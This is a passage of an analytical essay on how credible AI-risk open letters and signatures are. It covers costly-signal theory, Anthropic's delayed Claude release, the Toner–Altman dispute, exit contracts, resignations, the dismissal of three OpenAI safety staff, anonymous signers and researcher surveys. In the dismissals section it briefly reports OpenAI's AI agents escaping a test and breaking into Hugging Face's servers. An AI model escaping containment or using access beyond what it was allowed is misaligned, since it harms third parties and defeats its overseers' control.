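The sender bears installment costs after sending the signal, whatever it does later. A country that opens a military base abroad to show that it will defend an ally has to pay for the base's upkeep for years. A researcher who signs a statement might lose some consulting work every year afterwards. An observer may discount these costs because they are in the future and might never occur.

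The sender bears a reducible cost immediately but recovers some or all of it by following through. One of Quek's examples is a person who threatens to move out after a quarrel and has already packed their bags. An employee who threatens to resign over unsafe training is more believable if they have already found another job, because staying would waste the effort of finding it. A company that says it would join a verified pause could build the monitoring equipment in advance.

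Quek stresses that most real signals mix several kinds of cost. An employee's signature might lead to an argument with a manager today and slower promotion for years. But signing a minimal statement involves no promise that the employee could break, and no preparation that would benefit them if they kept one.

In December 2017 Quek tested all four kinds of cost in online experiments with 1,707 American adults. They read about a country that threatened to go to war over a piece of territory, and about what its threat cost, on a scale from 0 (free) to 10 (extremely costly). Then they rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). These were the average ratings:

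| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost made the threat more believable only if the country could recover it by following through. With the other three kinds of cost, respondents found a low-cost threat no more believable than one with no cost. This fits Fearon's conjecture that a small, half-hearted signal may reveal that the sender wasn't willing to send a bigger one. High costs made threats more believable for every kind except installment costs, where the difference from a threat with no cost could be due to chance.

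These numbers may not apply to AI statements. Respondents judged unnamed countries, whereas readers of an AI statement can look up the signers' jobs and opinions. The wording of the questions also seems to have mattered a lot. The average rating for a threat with a cost of 0 ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 across the four experiments, even though a cost of 0 means the same thing in each. That gap is wider than the effect of raising a sunk cost from 0 to 10. Still, if readers of AI statements react similarly, signers who take only a slight, visible risk may gain no credibility from it.

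### Anthropic's delay and the dispute at OpenAI

In *Decoding Intentions*, published in October 2023 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner apply Quek's four mechanisms to AI. They define costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a price if they back down. Strictly speaking, that describes only tied hands, since a sunk cost is gone whether or not the sender backs down, but they discuss all four mechanisms. For example, a public commitment to test AI models ties a government's or company's hands, while money spent on a testing facility is a sunk cost. Long-term accounting for the use of AI chips is an installment cost. Investment in models that are easier to interpret is a reducible cost, because it may pay off later.

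The paper also compares two signals from AI companies. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a "system card", a document describing the model's risks and safety tests. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner thought that researchers received the card well, but that it did less to show OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. ChatGPT had pressured competitors to hurry, and Google had created a fast track for its internal safety and ethics reviews. Anthropic, by contrast, held back its chatbot Claude until another company released a similar product. The paper treats this as a credible signal that Anthropic wanted to avoid "frantic corner-cutting", and classes the revenue it gave up as an installment cost.

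Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude is good evidence of caution if a company that cared less about safety would have released it at once. But a company might also delay a product because it is short of computing power or staff, or because it fears lawsuits. Yoder describes the same difficulty between states, where an observer can see a cooperative act but not which concern led to it. Outsiders also can't easily see a model that a company has chosen not to release, so the delay may go unnoticed and persuade no one.

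Dario Amodei later said in a podcast interview that Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT, and didn't release it for fear of starting an arms race, NDTV reports. He also said that Anthropic lost its lead in consumer AI as a result, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. His account supports the paper's interpretation, although he is not a neutral source, since a reputation for restraint is valuable to Anthropic.

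Publicity can offset the cost of holding a model back, as praise did in the example above. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos could find thousands of unpatched security holes and was too dangerous for public release. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts that the company offered the model to about forty companies instead. Unlike the 2022 decision, this one was public, but the announcement also advertised the model's power. The net cost to Anthropic was therefore its lost sales minus the value of that advertising.

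*Decoding Intentions* soon became part of a dispute because Toner sat on OpenAI's board. Sam Altman complained to her in an email that the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. He wrote that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," according to Futurism, which cites The New York Times. His remark fits the earlier point about jobs, since readers would probably have paid much less attention to the same paragraphs from a professor with no connection to the company. Ilya Sutskever, another director, later said in a deposition that he had found the paper a strange thing for her to write and close to obviously inappropriate.

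In November 2023 the board fired Altman, who returned within days, and Toner then left the board. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports Toner's account that Altman lied to other directors after the paper came out to push her off the board, when they were already seriously discussing whether to fire him. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that Altman had misled another director about whether Tasha McCauley, who was also on the board, wanted Toner removed. In testimony for the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, McCauley said the board had "real doubts" that it could trust what Altman told it (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). OpenAI disputed Toner's account. *Former OpenAI exec claims 'toxic atmosphere' and 'outright lying' prompted Altman coup* (ITPro) reports that the company pointed to a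 later review, which it said showed that the board had not acted for the reasons she gave.

People also disagree about whether the paper was the real cause of the quarrel. Willison (2023) quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who thought that Altman used "an inoffensive page in a paper no one read" as a pretext to remove Toner and gain a majority on the board. If Gwern was right, Altman might have found another pretext without the paper, and Toner's case is weak evidence of how risky it is to publish such criticism.

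Even if the paper did cause the quarrel, an observer can't conclude that Toner was willing to bear that cost to express her view. She told the board that she had been writing for academics, had not expected a wider audience and wished she had phrased things better. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that not all signals are intentional. A cost can only discourage people from signing if they expect it. In the example with evenly spread estimates, suppose everyone expects signing to cost 5 units and it turns out to cost 30. The signers' average estimate of the risk is still 27.5%, not the 40% it would be if they had expected a cost of 30.

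## What does signing cost, and who pays?

Signing an AI risk statement takes a minute and costs no money, but it may lead to a legal dispute, lost equity, career damage, or new rules on a product the signer helps to sell. An employee of an AI company could face all four, while a retired professor faces almost none of them. Signers may also gain something, such as praise, that partly offsets these harms.

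### Contracts that restrict criticism

Many employees of AI companies have agreed to limits on what they can say. Confidentiality clauses forbid them to reveal company secrets, and non-disparagement clauses forbid them to criticize the company, even if the criticism is true and reveals nothing secret. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to accept a lifelong non-disparagement clause and told them that if they refused, they could lose equity (a stake in the company) they had already earned. After the news site Vox reported this, OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from it.

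Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI #8* that the fallout was still going on when thirteen people published the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" on 4 June 2024. According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns.

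Six of the thirteen signers were anonymous, four of them current OpenAI employees and two former. The five OpenAI signers who gave their names had all left. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only signer who gave his name while still employed at either company. The sample is tiny, but it fits the idea that a company can hurt its current staff most. That two former employees also stayed anonymous suggests that leaving doesn't remove every risk. They may have feared for their equity or worried about what their next employer would think.

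VentureBeat reported that the letter asked companies to commit to four principles. Companies would not forbid criticism about risks or punish it by withholding equity. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts. They would tolerate open criticism as long as it did not reveal trade secrets, and they would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. The signers thought ordinary whistleblower laws protected them too little, because those laws mostly cover illegal acts and many of the dangers they had in mind were legal.

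*Pacing the Frontier* reveals no secrets and criticizes no company by name, so signing it probably carried almost no legal risk. But confidentiality still limits how much a signature can tell us. An employee can say that the risk is real but can't describe the internal test that convinced them. Platformer noted that the 2024 signers accused OpenAI of recklessness without offering many details. We should expect this both from people who have alarming evidence they can't share and from people who have none.

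### Two people who resigned

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. He told The New York Times that the equity he could lose was worth about $1.7 million, the vast majority of what he owned. After the Vox report, OpenAI said it had never taken back equity that former employees had earned and would not do so, which removed the threat.

Kokotajlo's refusal may therefore have cost him less than he feared, but the loss he expected is what matters, as with Toner's paper. If he saw an even chance that OpenAI would carry out its threat, he was accepting an expected loss of $850,000. His refusal would be much weaker evidence if he had known the company was bluffing. In return, he got the freedom to criticize OpenAI, which he soon used by signing "Right to Warn" under his own name.

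Jacob Coxon signed *Pacing the Frontier* by name in July 2026, while he worked at Anthropic. He resigned in September and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", according to AP's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees don't own their equity until they have stayed for six. So he left with no Anthropic equity, as Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*, though he still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Mills doesn't say how much the equity he gave up was worth.

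In July, he was one of roughly 400 Anthropic employees on the list, including the chief executive. Nobody could tell from his signature that he would give up more than the others.

The timing of Coxon's resignation makes it more informative. Someone who was merely tired of the job would have had good reason to wait two months for the equity, and could have published the same warning then. Leaving early suggests that Coxon thought the matter was urgent, or that he wanted people to believe him. He told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He also accused OpenAI of recklessness, which weakens the objection that he still profits if investors are impressed by OpenAI, since the accusation would be unlikely to impress them.

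His OpenAI equity makes the sacrifice harder to measure, since the same loss would hurt someone with no other savings more. Mills contrasts him with earlier researchers, particularly at Google, who resigned over safety after years of work, giving up future pay but presumably keeping the stock they had already secured.

A resignation is usually stronger evidence of conviction than a signature, but some acts fall between the two. AP reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon's post. They kept their salaries, but they endorsed an accusation against their own employer, which signing *Pacing the Frontier* did not require.

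### Dismissals at OpenAI

An employer can also fire an employee. On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The two sides give very different accounts of the dismissals.

OpenAI says an investigation found the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific violations (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

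The three replied in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate how its AI agents escaped a test in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was her access to an executive's email. She says the company gave her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

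Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to make sure AI systems can still be monitored. He says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety above the company's near-term interests. All three deny leaking a story to The Information, a technology news site, about a model that might be harder to monitor.

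Outsiders can't settle this dispute without seeing OpenAI's evidence. All three of those dismissed had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by name, but in these accounts neither side gives that as a reason, so it would be a mistake to treat the dismissals as a consequence of signing. Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees who signed. They included the company's chief scientist and head of safety, and OpenAI itself had endorsed the text.

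The dismissals could still affect what readers can infer from later signatures. The three former employees say that their old colleagues are now afraid to speak. If that is true, OpenAI staff will expect worse consequences the next time someone asks them to sign something critical, even if OpenAI's version of events is entirely correct. The next list would then probably have fewer signers, and they would be more worried on average.

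OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024. Woo and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, reported that it had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety, and Pavel Izmailov, who had also spent time on the safety team. It was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later said that he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers, which he considered normal practice. Both disputes were about information that employees handled or shared outside the company. Two cases at one company don't establish a rule, but they suggest that sharing information is riskier for an employee than sharing an opinion.

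Signing can also harm careers in ways that are harder for outsiders to see. Managers might leave an outspoken employee off a sensitive project without giving a reason. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that researchers at OpenAI who tried to publish work on the risks of very capable AI faced a "chilling effect", and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. People outside the companies can also depend on their goodwill. An organization like METR needs access to a company's models and staff, and Korbak, Wang and Balesni feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal as an excuse to restrict that access. A professional evaluator therefore has more to lose by signing than a professor who works only with public models.

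### Rules on one's own product

Someone at an AI company who asks the government to regulate AI may be asking for rules that reduce the company's value. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* had recent evidence of this risk. In the two months before the statement appeared, as Nolan describes, U.S. restrictions had led Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay the full release of another. The signers asked the same government to help develop tools for slowing the whole industry.

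*Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) reports on holdings that come to nearly $29 billion per founder. If new rules cut Anthropic's value by 1%, each founder would lose about $290 million.

However, one signature rarely decides whether a government acts. The expected commercial cost of signing is:

expected cost = loss if the rules are adopted × how much the signature raises the chance of adoption

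An employee with $2 million in equity who would lose a fifth of it under strict rules stands to lose $400,000. If one more name on a list of a thousand raises the chance of those rules by 1 in 100,000, signing costs the employee $4 on average. A founder with $29 billion who would also lose a fifth stands to lose $5.8 billion. If the founder's name raises the chance by a hundred times as much, or 1 in 1,000, signing costs the founder $5.8 million on average, which is 0.02% of the founder's wealth.

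These probabilities are made up, but any realistic numbers would give the same result. A demand that could cost a company billions may cost each signer very little, because each has so little effect on the outcome. *Pacing the Frontier* asked only for tools that a government might later use, which makes the expected loss even smaller. Some executives might also hope to profit from regulation, for instance if it held back their rivals.

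### Praise, publicity and an employer's approval

Mowshowitz called *Pacing the Frontier* the most important open letter in years, and several signers wrote publicly that they were proud to have signed it. But the same signature can please one group and annoy another, and whether a signer with both audiences gains or loses depends on whose opinion they care about. An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy was proud to have signed, but expected "accelerationist" followers, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, to dislike the statement. In the same post, viemccoy promised them to fight to prevent a permanent pause.

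Employees gain most easily from signing when their employer agrees with the statement. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* within about a day of its publication, and Anthropic noted in its endorsement that its chief executive and several cofounders had signed. From then on, an employee of either company who signed was publicly agreeing with their employer. Signing by name may even have helped an ambitious Anthropic employee more than it hurt them.

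People who signed before the launch could not have seen these endorsements, although some may have guessed or heard from colleagues what their employer would do. Their signatures are therefore somewhat better evidence of conviction than later ones. Mowshowitz reported no endorsement from Google or Meta, so employees of those companies had less reassurance.

Publicity can also reward someone who resigns. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the next day, and Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with his concerns. Someone who wanted to be famous might give up some equity for that much attention. But Coxon could hardly have counted on it, because very few resignation posts reach so many people.

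### Who hid their names

If employees fear the consequences of signing, we might expect many of them to sign anonymously. In the launch-day copy of the list for *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of the 1,134 signers, or 24%, are anonymous. Their entries still show an employer, so we can count them by company. The last column of the table gives estimates by the AI researcher Andrew Trask, which Mowshowitz reprinted:

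| Employer | Signers | Anonymous | Share anonymous | Estimated share of staff who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% | no estimate |

Trask's estimates are crude. He searched the statement's website for each company's name and divided the number of hits by the number of employees on LinkedIn, but a company's name can also appear outside the list of signers, for example in a comment. His figure of 10,219 employees for "Google / DeepMind" is far too small to cover all of Google, yet people from other parts of the company, such as its cloud business, also signed. The staff totals also include many people whom the organizers may never have contacted. Mowshowitz thought the organizers had concentrated on senior people, and noted that far more than 4% of the biggest names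 had signed.

Google had the highest share of anonymous signers and the lowest estimated share of staff who signed. Both would make sense if signing felt riskier there, in a company that had not endorsed the statement. But Meta hadn't endorsed it either, and its share of anonymous signers was about the same as OpenAI's. (With only 62 signers, the figure for Meta is fragile. Five more anonymous signers in place of named ones would have raised it to 26%.)

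Anthropic's chief executive signed, yet its employees were more likely to hide their names than OpenAI's, so fear of the boss can't be the whole reason. Some may have worried about harassment by strangers, a visa application or a future employer, and others may dislike having their names on the internet. A larger share of Anthropic's staff also signed. If people who enjoy public debate sign first, a company where more of the staff sign will have more shy people among its signers.

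The share of anonymous signers also leaves out everyone who was too afraid to sign at all. Two companies might each have 100 employees who agree with a statement. At the first, where people are slightly nervous, 60 sign by name, 30 sign anonymously and 10 don't sign, so a third of the signers are anonymous. At the second, people are too frightened to trust the organizers to keep their names secret. Only 20 sign by name and 5 anonymously, so a fifth of the signers are anonymous. A reader who used this share to measure fear would wrongly conclude that people at the first company were more afraid.

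An anonymous signature is still evidence of what the signer believes. An anonymous signer avoids most of the risk but also gives up the praise. At Anthropic, someone who signed by name might have wanted to please the chief executive, but an anonymous colleague could not have had that motive. Where the employer approves of a statement, an anonymous signature may therefore be slightly better evidence than a named one.

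### Checking that the signers are real

An anonymous signature is credible only if readers trust the organizers to have checked it. Organizers can check by sending a confirmation link to the signer's work email address. If the person opens the link, the organizers know that somebody with an account at the company wants to sign, and they can publish the employer without the name. They don't learn whether the person is a senior researcher or a temporary contractor unless they also look the person up. The employer runs the email system and may be able to see who received the link, and the most frightened employees might refuse to sign for that reason alone.

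Organizers may also know more about signers than they publish. One OpenAI signer appears on the list for *Pacing the Frontier* as Roon, the name he uses on social media. He said he had signed with his real name and that the organizers decided the pseudonym was "cooler". Many people in AI know who Roon is and would remember what he signed, so the pseudonym probably protected him very little.

False names can appear on a statement when no one checks the signatures, as happened with the 2023 pause letter. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was listed as a signatory and had to tell people that he had not signed and that he disagreed with the letter's premise.

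A few false names can make signatures on a demanding statement much weaker evidence of worry. In the earlier example of a call for an immediate pause, 20% of worried researchers and 2% of unworried ones signed, so a signature had a likelihood ratio of 10. Now suppose pranksters add the names of 2% of the non-signers in each group. About 21.6% of worried researchers and 4% of unworried ones will then appear on the list, and the ratio falls to about 5.5. If 60% of worried and 30% of unworried researchers sign a mild statement, the same pranks lower the ratio only from 2 to about 1.9. The ratio falls more for the demanding statement because so few unworried researchers sign it themselves that a few false names double their number on the list.

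Weak checks also make a genuine signature less of a commitment. If a manager complains, the signer can claim that somebody else added the name.

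## What did the people who signed believe and intend?

Many early signers of the 2023 pause letter did not expect a pause, and some did not want one. Two MIT students learned this by asking them within weeks of the letter's release. Their paper, *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), describes the signers' reasons, which a reader could not have guessed from the list of names.

### Why people signed the pause letter

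Struckman and Kupiec emailed the first hundred signers whose addresses were public, along with nearly every early signer connected to MIT. Their 143 emails brought 37 contributions. They interviewed 21 signers and offered those without time for an interview a choice of two online forms. The interviewees came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

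The longer form included questions about why people had signed, what they wanted the letter to achieve and what made them nervous about AI. It also included statements to rate from 1 to 5, for example that a moratorium was necessary, that it would happen, and that AI with unintended goals was a greater concern than malicious use.

Almost none of the signers had much hope of a six-month pause, and more than a few thought it was unrealistic or the wrong step. A large majority did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter warn about, and only a few shared its focus on human survival. The paper gives no exact counts for these groups. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signer hadn't read the whole letter.

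The list of signatures doesn't show how much the signers' views differed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed expected a pause, and said he didn't want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing. James Koppel, who works on software quality, thought it was unsafe to develop anything more powerful than GPT-4, and argued that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build powerful AI.

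Most of them signed to get attention. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators because he thought they, rather than a thousand signatures, could make a difference. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave companies some cover for being cautious. Joe Kwon, who works on making AI models more reliable, would have been happy with the publicity even if the moratorium failed. Baeza-Yates signed partly because he expected the other signatories to give the letter an impact.

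Their worries also varied. Most interviewees mentioned job losses. Others talked about misinformation, fraud, emotional attachment to chatbots, or the concentration of power in a few companies. But all thought that AI was developing too fast, and none thought it could be left entirely to the free market. A signature on the pause letter was therefore good evidence that the signer thought somebody should slow AI down or regulate it, but not that they feared extinction or even wanted the six-month pause.

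Someone who signs a specific demand may not believe that meeting it would be good, because they may not expect anyone to meet it. Suppose a signer thinks that a letter has a 50% chance of starting a useful public debate and a 1% chance of causing a pause. Even if they think a pause would do ten times as much harm as the debate would do good, they should sign, because the expected benefit (0.5 × 1) is five times the expected harm (0.01 × 10).

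### How far 37 signers can stand for the rest

By late May 2023 the letter had over 50,000 signatures, so the 37 people interviewed were fewer than one in a thousand. They were also unusual, since the Future of Life Institute had personally approached hundreds of experts before publishing the letter. People who signed later had seen the news coverage, and many had no professional connection to AI. We can learn very little about them from the interviews.

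The 37 may also differ from the 106 people who didn't reply. A signer who disliked being seen as a doomsayer had a good reason to talk to two students, while someone who agreed with every line may have felt they had nothing to add. Most of the interviews took place about a month after the letter came out, when there was no sign of a pause. Some who had hoped for one may have preferred to say they never expected it.

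Still, a majority of 37 is at least 19 people. Even if the other 106 people Struckman and Kupiec contacted all expected an apocalypse, at least 13% of those contacted had signed without expecting one. So not everyone on the list feared extinction, although we can't tell from the study how many did.

### Seventy comments on one statement

By the end of launch day, 70 of the 1,134 signers of *Pacing the Frontier* had left a comment on its website. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world is in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", and that we must slow it down to survive. His colleague Dean Ball said in a post that Mowshowitz reprinted that he did not know whether or when it might be necessary to slow progress, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan for doing so.

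Signers disagreed about how dangerous AI development already is. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called it "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing" to build machines smarter than humans without knowing how to control them. Jeremy Hadfield, also at Anthropic, did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were most likely, but that the risk of catastrophe was high enough to take seriously.

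They also disagreed about slowing down. Luke Bennett of Anthropic saw nothing to lose if everyone slowed down together, and Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want an indefinite ban on AI development. But Danny Sawyer of Google warned that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a carefully planned attempt to a sudden reaction to a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wasn't sure that automated AI research was the right target, and hoped that any new tools would not be excessive. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wanted the industry to slow down by moving more of its effort into safety research, not by doing less research and development.

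A few signers mainly wanted other people to see that they had signed, partly to change what their colleagues and rivals believed about each other. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said the statement helped to establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Jeff Klingner of Google made the same point. He thought people in China, the United States and the various labs could coordinate once they all saw that the others wanted to slow down too.

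In a later post, which appears in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Ball wrote that most of the signers he knew, himself included, had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. This may be true of the signers he knew, but as a description of signers in general it is hard to reconcile with Gao's comment or Carroll's.

The comments come from only 6% of signers, probably those with the most to say. They also come mostly from named signers, about 7.5% of whom left a comment, compared with 1.9% of anonymous signers. Commenters knew that employers and journalists might read what they wrote, so some may have toned it down. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?*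 (2026) reproduces his post.

Unlike Vardi and Baeza-Yates, nearly all the commenters supported the request they had signed. This may be partly because people rarely attack a statement on its own website. But the request was also modest enough that someone with doubts could sincerely support it. A reader can be fairly confident that a typical signer of *Pacing the Frontier* wants the tools to exist, but can't tell whether that person would want anyone to use them.

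### What researchers say when nobody publishes their names

People have less reason to worry about how their answers will look when a survey publishes only totals. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues. It released the 2024 results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

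The questions have stayed almost the same from one round to the next, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. One is how likely it is that future AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered this version in 2023 gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Other respondents got one of two variants, one of which was about the next hundred years. The median was 5% for one variant and 10% for the other.

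Everyone in the 2023 round also estimated the chance that the long-run effects of AI would be extremely bad, such as human extinction, and the median was again 5%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Yet 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of these optimists still saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad one. Many of them could honestly have signed the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction, so a signature on it doesn't show that the signer is more worried than a typical AI researcher.

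The survey also recruited people differently from an open letter. For the 2023 round, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers, everyone it could contact who had published at any of six venues. It offered to pay them and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% took part. Most of them could not have known in advance that the survey would ask about extinction, whereas people who sign an open letter know what they are signing.

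However, worried researchers may have been more likely to respond. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calculated how much this could skew the results. About 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similarly bad. If such people were three times as likely as others to answer, the share among all researchers would be about 20%.

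AI Impacts thinks any such bias is probably small. It looked separately at respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and their median estimate was also 5%. These respondents had little reason to answer the survey out of concern about extinction, so this is good evidence that worried volunteers did not produce the median, though they may still have raised the share of high estimates.

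Self-selection can have a much larger effect when people choose to take part because of the topic. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* asked the audience of an event at Harvard a similar question. Before the event, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. The audience answered more than two years after the researchers, and the question was worded slightly differently, so self-selection may not explain the whole gap. But people who sign an open letter about AI risk also choose to do so because of the topic, so their average estimate is probably a poor guide to what the rest of the field believes.

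A survey answer is still cheap talk. Respondents know that journalists and politicians may read the results, so someone who wants stricter rules could exaggerate. But no single respondent can change the results much. If one of the 1,321 thought the risk was 10% and answered 90%, the mean would rise by 0.06 percentage points and the median would not move.

### When survey answers and signatures don't match

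Andrew Trask crudely estimated that about 10% of Anthropic's staff and 3% of OpenAI's had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by the evening it appeared. In the 2023 survey, at least 38% of researchers put the chance of something as bad as extinction at 10% or more. These figures describe different groups, so the gap between them doesn't show that most worried employees were afraid to sign. The survey covered researchers who had published papers, and it took place three years earlier. The company totals include salespeople, recruiters and others whom the organizers may never have contacted.

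The survey and the statement also covered different questions. Someone can see a 10% risk and still think that slowing down would make things worse, and respondents in 2023 disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. A later survey came closer to asking about policy, and more than half of the AI researchers who took part favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). But *Pacing the Frontier* did not call for either, so Hadfield or Sawyer could have opposed a slowdown in the survey and still signed the statement.

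To learn how publicity affects signing, a researcher would have to show the same text to similar people at the same time. They could ask a random half of 1,000 employees whether they agree with the text and invite the other half to sign it by name. If 60% agreed but only 20% signed, something about signing in public must have put people off, though it might be a dislike of petitions rather than fear of a manager. If 30% agreed and 50% signed, some people must have signed a text they didn't agree with.

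Even if the share of people who sign a text equals the share who agree with it, some signers may not believe what they signed. Suppose 40% of people agree with a text and 40% sign it. A quarter of the signers might disagree with it and have signed to please a friend, while an equal number of people who agree with it didn't sign.

### People who share the concern but don't sign

Some people leave a statement unsigned for reasons unrelated to AI. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post from August, begins with its author's regret at having missed signing *Pacing the Frontier* because of a vacation, then supports the statement without reservation.

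Others object to the wording. Struckman and Kupiec point out that their study leaves out people who shared the pause letter's caution but rejected its solution or its reasoning. Vardi disagreed with almost every line and signed anyway. A colleague with the same opinions might have refused, because people differ in how much of a text they must agree with before signing it. The OpenAI employee viemccoy called *Pacing the Frontier* the first letter of its kind that seemed "meaningfully reasonable", because it asked the government for something that labs can't do on their own. If viemccoy didn't sign earlier letters, that would not show indifference to the risks.

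People may also distrust the organizer or whoever would carry out the demand. AI Impacts knows of a few researchers who avoid its survey for reasons connected with their opinions. A very small informal poll suggested that such people might make up 10% of those who don't respond, though AI Impacts doubts the share is that high. Distrust probably matters more for an open letter, because signers publicly support somebody else's campaign. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI described his signature on *Pacing the Frontier* as "a bit of a conflicted endorsement". He opposes regulatory capture and is wary of how any government might use such powerful technology. Someone with the same fear of AI and slightly more fear of governments might not have signed.

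Some people may also decline to sign because they want to save their credibility for later appeals. A scientist who advises legislators may think they can make only one or two public appeals before people start to treat them as an activist. They might then skip a mild statement and wait for a bill that is close to passing. If so, some of the people who are most worried could be missing from the list of signatories to a mild statement.

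Because people have so many reasons not to sign, a missing name is usually very weak evidence that someone isn't worried. If half of a company's employees are worried, and 15% of the worried ones and 5% of the others sign a statement, about 10% of the staff will have signed, which is close to the estimate for Anthropic. An observer who sees an employee's name should then raise the chance that they are worried from 50% to 75%, but if the name is missing, should lower it only to 47%. A missing name can be much more informative when nearly everyone who agrees with a statement signs it, but no AI company has come close to that.

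### Do signers do more afterwards?

A signature might also help predict what someone will do next. People who have supported a cause in public may want to live up to it, or they may feel that they have done their part. *The Nature of Slacktivism* (Kristofferson, White and Peloza, 2014) tested this with small gestures of support for charitable causes. People who made the gesture in private were more willing to give real help later than those who made it in public. The paper's proposed explanation is that a public gesture already satisfies the wish to look good, while a private one reminds people of their own values. The size of this effect depended on how closely people felt the cause matched their values.

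If the same is true of AI statements, anonymous signers might do more afterwards than named ones. But employees who work on AI safety are likely to care about the subject already, so the public gesture may not weaken their later efforts. Signing by name also exposes an employee to risks that small gestures for a charity don't involve, which might deter the least committed people from doing it.

Coxon signed by name and gave up his Anthropic equity six weeks later, but we can't infer from one case what signers usually do. His resignation made the news, while hundreds of other signers stayed in their jobs and nobody wrote about them. To find out whether signing predicts later effort, researchers would have to follow all the signers and similar employees who didn't sign, then compare how many in each group went on to make a bigger sacrifice than signing.

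## Should we believe AI company leaders who sign warnings about AI?

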